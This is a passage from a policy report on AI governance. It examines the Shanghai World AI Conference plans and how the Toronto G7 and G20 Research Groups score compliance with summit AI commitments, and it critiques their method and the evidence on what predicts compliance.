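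Both ideas rely on powers governments already have as buyers and regulators. A ministry in Barbados could put a right to disconnect into its next software contract without asking the UN, and a reporter could later ask to see the clause. But Barbados is a small customer, and a large AI company might decline to sell on those terms. The condition would be harder to refuse if several Caribbean governments bought together, or if the EU demanded the same thing. Making market access depend on the Paris Call would require a much more precise text, since a company can meet several of the Call's promises without changing what it does.

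### Shanghai's faster plans

China showed how quickly one government can publish. Its World AI Conference and high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai produced a chair's statement, which Beijing Review published as *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) on 17 July, ten days after the Geneva Dialogue ended. López and Tammsaar needed two months for theirs. Chinese ministries also issued action plans at the conference. The ministries did not have to wait for 192 other governments to agree, and they can give orders and budgets to their own officials, so a ministry's plan is more likely to lead to action than most UN texts.

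The plans commit only China. Other governments did not negotiate them, and attending the conference did not oblige anyone to carry them out. If a Chinese ministry promises training places for foreign officials, an African government can accept or decline them, but it has little say over what the courses teach and no way to hold the ministry to its promise if the places never appear.

China is trying to gain wider support through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025 and which reportedly has 29 signatories. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an ambition to build an alternative institutional structure for AI governance. An organisation with a wealthy sponsor may attract countries tired of waiting for the UN's fund. But a government that signs up has not adopted the Chinese ministries' plans, and fewer than a fifth as many countries have signed as sent delegations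 to Geneva. The organisation will become a rival source of commitments only if its members accept specific duties of their own.

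## How compliance with summit commitments is scored, and what predicts it

The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has graded G7 members every year since 1996 on whether they keep their summit commitments, using the longest-running method for scoring them. A sister group has done the same for the G20 since its leaders first met in 2008. Both rely on volunteers, many of them students, who work from public sources. Seven AI commitments that G7 and G20 leaders made between 2019 and 2025 scored between 88 and 100 per cent. But several of them were easy to keep, and the scores don't measure whether the governments' actions had the intended effect.

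### From a sentence to a score

Scorers first identify the commitments in the texts a summit publishes. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) counts a sentence as a commitment only if it is discrete, precise, politically binding, about the future and addressed to the members themselves. Sentences with "we will" or "we pledge" usually qualify, while those with "we welcome", "we urge" or "we note" do not. By this test, most of the deliverables from the New Delhi AI summit would not be commitments, because governments only took note of them. Coders also split compound promises, so a pledge to import less energy through conservation and alternative sources counts as two commitments, one for each method.

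Leaders make far more commitments than volunteers can check, so the G7 group now assesses about 20 per summit. In choosing them, it tries to cover every major subject and the host's priorities. It also considers whether members can act on a commitment within a year and whether reliable information will be available.

For each commitment, an analyst then writes guidelines that define its main words, often using a dictionary, and set out what earns each score.

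| Score | Meaning | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Full or nearly full compliance | 100 |
| 0 | Partial compliance or work in progress | 50 |
| −1 | No compliance, or action against the commitment | 0 |

Analysts gather evidence for two to five months, starting with government press releases, then turning to international organisations and major news outlets. They normally count only what a member did after the summit. The main exception is a government that had already done everything it promised, which gets full marks as long as it doesn't backtrack. If a thorough search finds nothing, the member gets −1.

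The G7 group publishes an interim report about halfway through the year and a final one just before the next summit. It considers comments on its drafts and can change a score when someone supplies new evidence. Governments can comment like anyone else, but the group never attributes comments, so readers can't tell whether a government persuaded the group to raise its score. Some leaders notice the results. In 2015, German chancellor Angela Merkel publicly cited Toronto's compliance scores of about 80 per cent for the G7 and 87 per cent for Germany.

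The scorers convert the mean of the members' scores, *m*, to a percentage using the formula (*m* + 1) / 2 × 100. A G7 whose members all started work on every commitment and finished none would have a mean of 0 and score 50 per cent.

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) gives the G7 an average score of 80 per cent for its 2025 summit in Canada, but members fully complied in about two thirds of cases. Of the 160 individual scores (20 commitments for each of eight members, including the EU), 106 were for full compliance, 45 for partial and nine for none. The average is higher than the rate of full compliance because partial compliance earns half credit.

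### One AI commitment worked through

At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, G7 leaders promised to work toward AI that promotes inclusion and "equal opportunities in the world of work". The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) assessed what members did to keep this promise over the next eleven months.

The promise has no numerical target, deadline or responsible body, so the analysts had to decide what would satisfy it. For full compliance, they required at least four "strong" actions, such as funding research on how AI will change jobs or setting up retraining programmes. One to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones such as attending meetings, would count as partial compliance. A member that promoted AI at work but did nothing for inclusion would get −1.

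Canada's record has 27 dated entries and earned a score of +1. The entries include a fund of up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for computing power, and a new AI safety institute. Four entries announce the same C$200 million regional programme, once nationally and three times for particular regions, and it is unclear from the guidelines whether these count as one strong action or four. Other entries have little to do with the commitment. Canada got credit for talks with the leaders of Indonesia, South Korea and Japan, and for funding Ottawa companies whose technologies included drones that monitor avalanches. Canada probably did take four strong actions under such a loose definition, but few entries describe help for a disadvantaged group.

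France received 0. Its evidence included plans for an AI training course for finance ministry staff and a meeting at which labour ministers reaffirmed equal access to good jobs. Both countries' records include an announcement by President Macron and Canada's prime minister that they would continue to cooperate on AI. France may have done less than Canada, or its actions may have been harder for the analysts to find. The group acknowledges that incomplete information tends to lower a score.

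Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU received +1. The mean is (7 × 1 + 0) / 8 = 0.875, and the percentage is (0.875 + 1) / 2 × 100 = 93.75, which the report rounds to 94.

Three months earlier, the G7 Research Group's *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2025) had given Italy a score of 0 and reported an average of 88 per cent. Because there are only eight members, a one-step change in one member's score changes the average by about six percentage points. A gap of a few points between two commitments may therefore depend on one analyst's view of one country.

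### How AI commitments have scored

The table lists the scores for seven AI commitments since 2019.

| Summit | Commitment, in brief | Score |
|---|---|---|
| G7 Biarritz, 2019 | Continue to explore ways to share AI research and good practice | 100% |
| G7 Cornwall, 2021 | Rally partners around a human-centred approach before an AI summit in Paris | 94% |
| G7 Hiroshima, 2023 | One of six commitments on AI | 100% |
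| G20 New Delhi, 2023 | Promote cooperation and further discussions on governing AI | 100% |
| G7 Apulia, 2024 | Foster inclusion and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | 88% |
| G7 Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

Drawing on some of these results, John Kirton, who directs the G20 group, reported in *G7 AI Governance* (2025) that G7 members' compliance on AI had averaged 92 per cent since 2018, against 78 per cent for all subjects since the G7 began. He concluded that what leaders promise together "their governments then do back home". The AI average rests on four commitments, including one from 2018 on retraining workers that scored 75 per cent.

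The comparison also overstates how well AI commitments did, because scores on all subjects have been high in recent years. The G7's overall average was 90 per cent for the 2021 summit, 96 for 2023, 92 for 2024 and 80 for 2025. AI commitments scored two to eight points higher than other commitments from the same summit. Three of those four gaps are smaller than the effect of changing one member's score by one step.

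Average compliance is lower for a broader group of commitments. The G7 Research Group's *G7 France* (2026), a collection of articles for the Évian summit, puts it at 74 per cent over 22 assessments covering digital technology, AI and quantum technology, slightly below the average for all subjects.

There is even less evidence for the G20. The *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (Wu and Kaur, 2025) covered 13 of the summit's 174 commitments, none of them specifically about AI. The closest was a commitment to work with digital platforms on transparency, which scored 79 per cent, compared with an overall average of 70 per cent.

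### What goes with higher compliance

The Toronto researchers also study whether the wording of a promise affects whether members keep it. Their manual defines more than 20 "compliance catalysts", including a timetable, a numerical target, a sum of money, a named international organisation and an instruction to ministers. Coders mark each as present or absent. The manual's chapters on method don't estimate how much any catalyst raises compliance, and the figures available elsewhere mostly just compare averages.

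| Possible predictor | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly binding verbs | 21 commitments from the 1996 summit | 78% with strong verbs, 60% with weak ones |
| Strongly binding verbs | 20 commitments from the 2025 summit, final scores | About 84% with strong verbs, 74% with weak ones |
| Strongly binding verbs | G7 energy commitments | 86% with strong verbs, 81% with weak ones |
| Naming an outside institution | G7 energy commitments | 78%, lower than either group above |
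| Making fewer commitments | 20 summits, 1996 to 2015 | 74% for the ten summits with the fewest, 78% for the ten with the most |

Strong verbs are the most consistent predictor of compliance. A verb is strong if it commits members to do more than before, like "implement" or "build", and weak if it commits them only to "reaffirm" or "continue" something.

But the effect is probably much smaller than the Global Governance Program reports. In a passage added to the manual in March 2026, Kirton gives interim scores for the 2025 summit of 78 per cent for commitments with strong verbs and 35 per cent for those with weak verbs. But he had halved the weak-verb score as a penalty for low ambition. Since all 20 commitments averaged 75 per cent, the eight with weak verbs must have averaged about 70 per cent before the penalty. In the final scores the gap was about ten points, and more than half of it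 came from one failed promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals.

By contrast, Kokotsis (2026), in *G7 France*, found lower compliance with energy commitments that referred to outside agencies or institutions. Leaders may turn to an institution when a problem is already difficult, so this doesn't prove that naming one lowers compliance. Kokotsis still advised the G7 to set up energy institutions of its own, hold a ministerial meeting after the summit and set clear deadlines.

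Deadlines and ministerial meetings could well help, since they give officials a reason to finish work by a certain day. But officials may also be more willing to accept a deadline for work they already expect to complete, in which case a simple comparison would overstate the deadline's effect. The 2025 commitments provide almost no evidence on this because only one of the 20, a promise on deforestation by 2030, included a date. It scored 75 per cent.

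There is little evidence that leaders comply better when they make fewer commitments. In the G7 Research Group's yearly figures for 1996 to 2015, the correlation between the number of commitments and the compliance score is about +0.2, when better compliance with fewer commitments would make it negative. With 20 summits, a correlation that weak can't be distinguished from chance. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, noted that leaders made 68 per cent fewer commitments in 2025, yet compliance fell from 92 to 80 per cent. The G7 Research Group also found that the six summits with the best compliance on trade were among those that averaged 22 trade commitments, more than double the usual ten.

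None of this means that leaders should promise more. A long communiqué may simply give those who select promises for scoring more measurable ones to choose from. The subject matter and political mood also change from year to year.

Commitments on new subjects don't seem to score lower than those on old ones. Three commitments on quantum technology, which no G7 summit had covered before, averaged 84 per cent at the interim stage in 2025, while two on the long-standing subject of migration averaged 85. Two on wildfires, also a largely new subject, averaged only 60. Kirton concludes that novelty makes no difference, but seven commitments are too few to establish that.

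Rapson and Kirton (2024) used machine learning to look for patterns in G7 and G20 commitments. A model trained on compliance scores might help officials word commitments, but it would reproduce the scorers' preferences, including any preference for easy promises.

### Problems with the scores, and the scorers' replies

The most obvious problem with compliance scores is that easy promises score well. At Biarritz, G7 leaders undertook only to "continue to explore ways" to advance their work on AI, and the G7 Research Group's *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (2020) gave every member full marks. At New Delhi, the G20 promised further discussions, and the G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) gave all 20 members, including China, Russia and the United States, the full score of +1. Governments were discussing AI constantly in 2024, so this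 promise would have been hard to break.

An average score can hide failure on the most important commitments. Suppose G7 leaders make four commitments on AI: to hold a conference, share research, continue their discussions and agree limits on severe risks. All eight members do the first three and none does the fourth. The mean is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 0.5, which converts to 75 per cent, close to the G7's long-run average. A newspaper could report respectable compliance on AI in a year when no member kept the only commitment that would have constrained anyone. Giving that commitment three times the weight of each of the others would lower the score to 50 per cent, but someone would have to choose the weights.

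Kirton tries to deal with this by halving scores for weak verbs, but a verb can be a poor guide to difficulty. The New Delhi promise to promote further discussions would presumably escape the penalty, because "promote" counts as strong. The critical minerals roadmap was the 2025 commitment that members found hardest to keep, with a score of 31 per cent, even though "develop a roadmap" counts as weak.

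Members may also have acted for reasons unrelated to the summit. Canada's AI safety institute, part of its evidence for the Apulia commitment, drew on money from a national budget that the government had presented before leaders met. The G7 (2025) account of how members are carrying out their AI adoption roadmap lists C$925.6 million as part of Canada's contribution, but Canada had already set aside C$800 million of that. The scorers reply that they do not require proof that a summit caused an action, and they accept that nobody can assume it did without tracing the decision step by step. That describes the method fairly, but Kirton's claim that governments go home and do what they promised can easily be read as saying that summits cause the actions.

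Scorers give credit for a new law or programme whether or not it achieves anything. Their manual is explicit about this, classing government action as "first-order" compliance and treating its results separately. They argue that they are judging members against what leaders promised, not against what would solve the problem. This is reasonable, since a government controls its own laws and budgets but not how companies respond. Their suggested step towards measuring impact, multiplying a member's compliance score by the size of its economy, is less convincing because it would give the United States more credit for an ineffective law than Canada for an effective one.

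Scores also depend on which commitments are assessed. Up to 2015 the G7 group had assessed 477 of 4,634 commitments, about one in ten. It has assessed a smaller share of AI commitments, one of 25 for 2024 and two of nearly 50 for 2025. Both of the 2025 ones concern the adoption of AI, so their scores don't measure how members handled its risks. The scorers say that they choose commitments to represent the summit as a whole, and that the ones they choose are not always the most important on their subject. The sample may therefore be adequate for an overall G7 average but not for conclusions about AI. The groups' regular reports also leave out the separate AI summits, so the abandoned Seoul thresholds didn't lower anyone's score. Still, having outsiders choose what to score is an advantage over the UN's own tracker, for which UN offices presumably propose the milestones.

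Finally, analysts can disagree, even about the number of commitments. Kirton counted 25 AI commitments at the 2024 summit, while Scott (2026), in *G7 France*, put AI at over 85 per cent of 33 technology commitments, or at least 28. The total for 2025 is 148, 149 or 150, depending on the publication. These differences are small, but some of the scoring rules could produce larger ones. For example, the manual tells analysts to give −1 when they find no evidence, while its report template tells them to exclude members for whom data are unavailable. If seven members fully comply and analysts find nothing on the eighth, the first rule gives a score of 88 per cent and the second gives 100. The manual's chapters on scoring do not require a second analyst to score the same evidence independently, which would show how often analysts agree.

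The scorers' best defence is that they publish their evidence. For example, a reader who thinks avalanche drones are irrelevant to equal opportunities can remove that entry and rescore Canada. Stelling and colleagues similarly published their reasons for each score they gave a company's safety framework. Neither group can demand confidential files as the EU's auditors can, so both depend heavily on what governments or companies choose to make public.

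### What an outcome measure would need

G7 members scored 88 per cent on their 2025 promise to sustain investment in AI programmes for smaller firms, with only Japan and the United States at partial compliance. The score reflects money and programmes. An outcome measure would require much more, because it would have to show whether small firms became more productive.

Researchers would first need a baseline record of how many firms used AI, and for what, before the programmes began. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) contains some of this data. In Germany, for example, 28.2 per cent of companies with 50 to 249 employees used AI, against 16.9 per cent of those with 10 to 49. But national surveys use different methods, and the G7 cautions against close comparisons between countries. Asking the same question in the same country every year would avoid much of that difficulty.

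They would also need a comparison group, because firms are adopting AI without government help. If a programme has more qualified applicants than money, researchers could compare firms that narrowly won a grant with firms that narrowly missed one. Otherwise, a government could open a programme in some regions a year before others. In either case, researchers should decide in advance what counts as success, such as higher output per worker, and follow the firms for several years, which is longer than the Research Groups' one-year cycle allows.

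Most of the necessary data are confidential. Ministries hold records of who applied for a grant, and tax or statistics offices hold records of how each firm performed afterwards. Governments would have to let researchers link the two sets of records under privacy rules and publish the results even if they were disappointing.

Promises about the safety of advanced AI would be harder to measure, because the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. Researchers could instead track the share of new models that independent testers examined before release, how many serious flaws the testers found and how many the developers fixed. They could also compare developers covered by a promise with those that were not. They would need the companies' test records and incident reports, including reports of incidents that never became public. Without these, researchers could not tell whether a rise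 in reported incidents meant that AI systems had become more dangerous or that companies were reporting more honestly.
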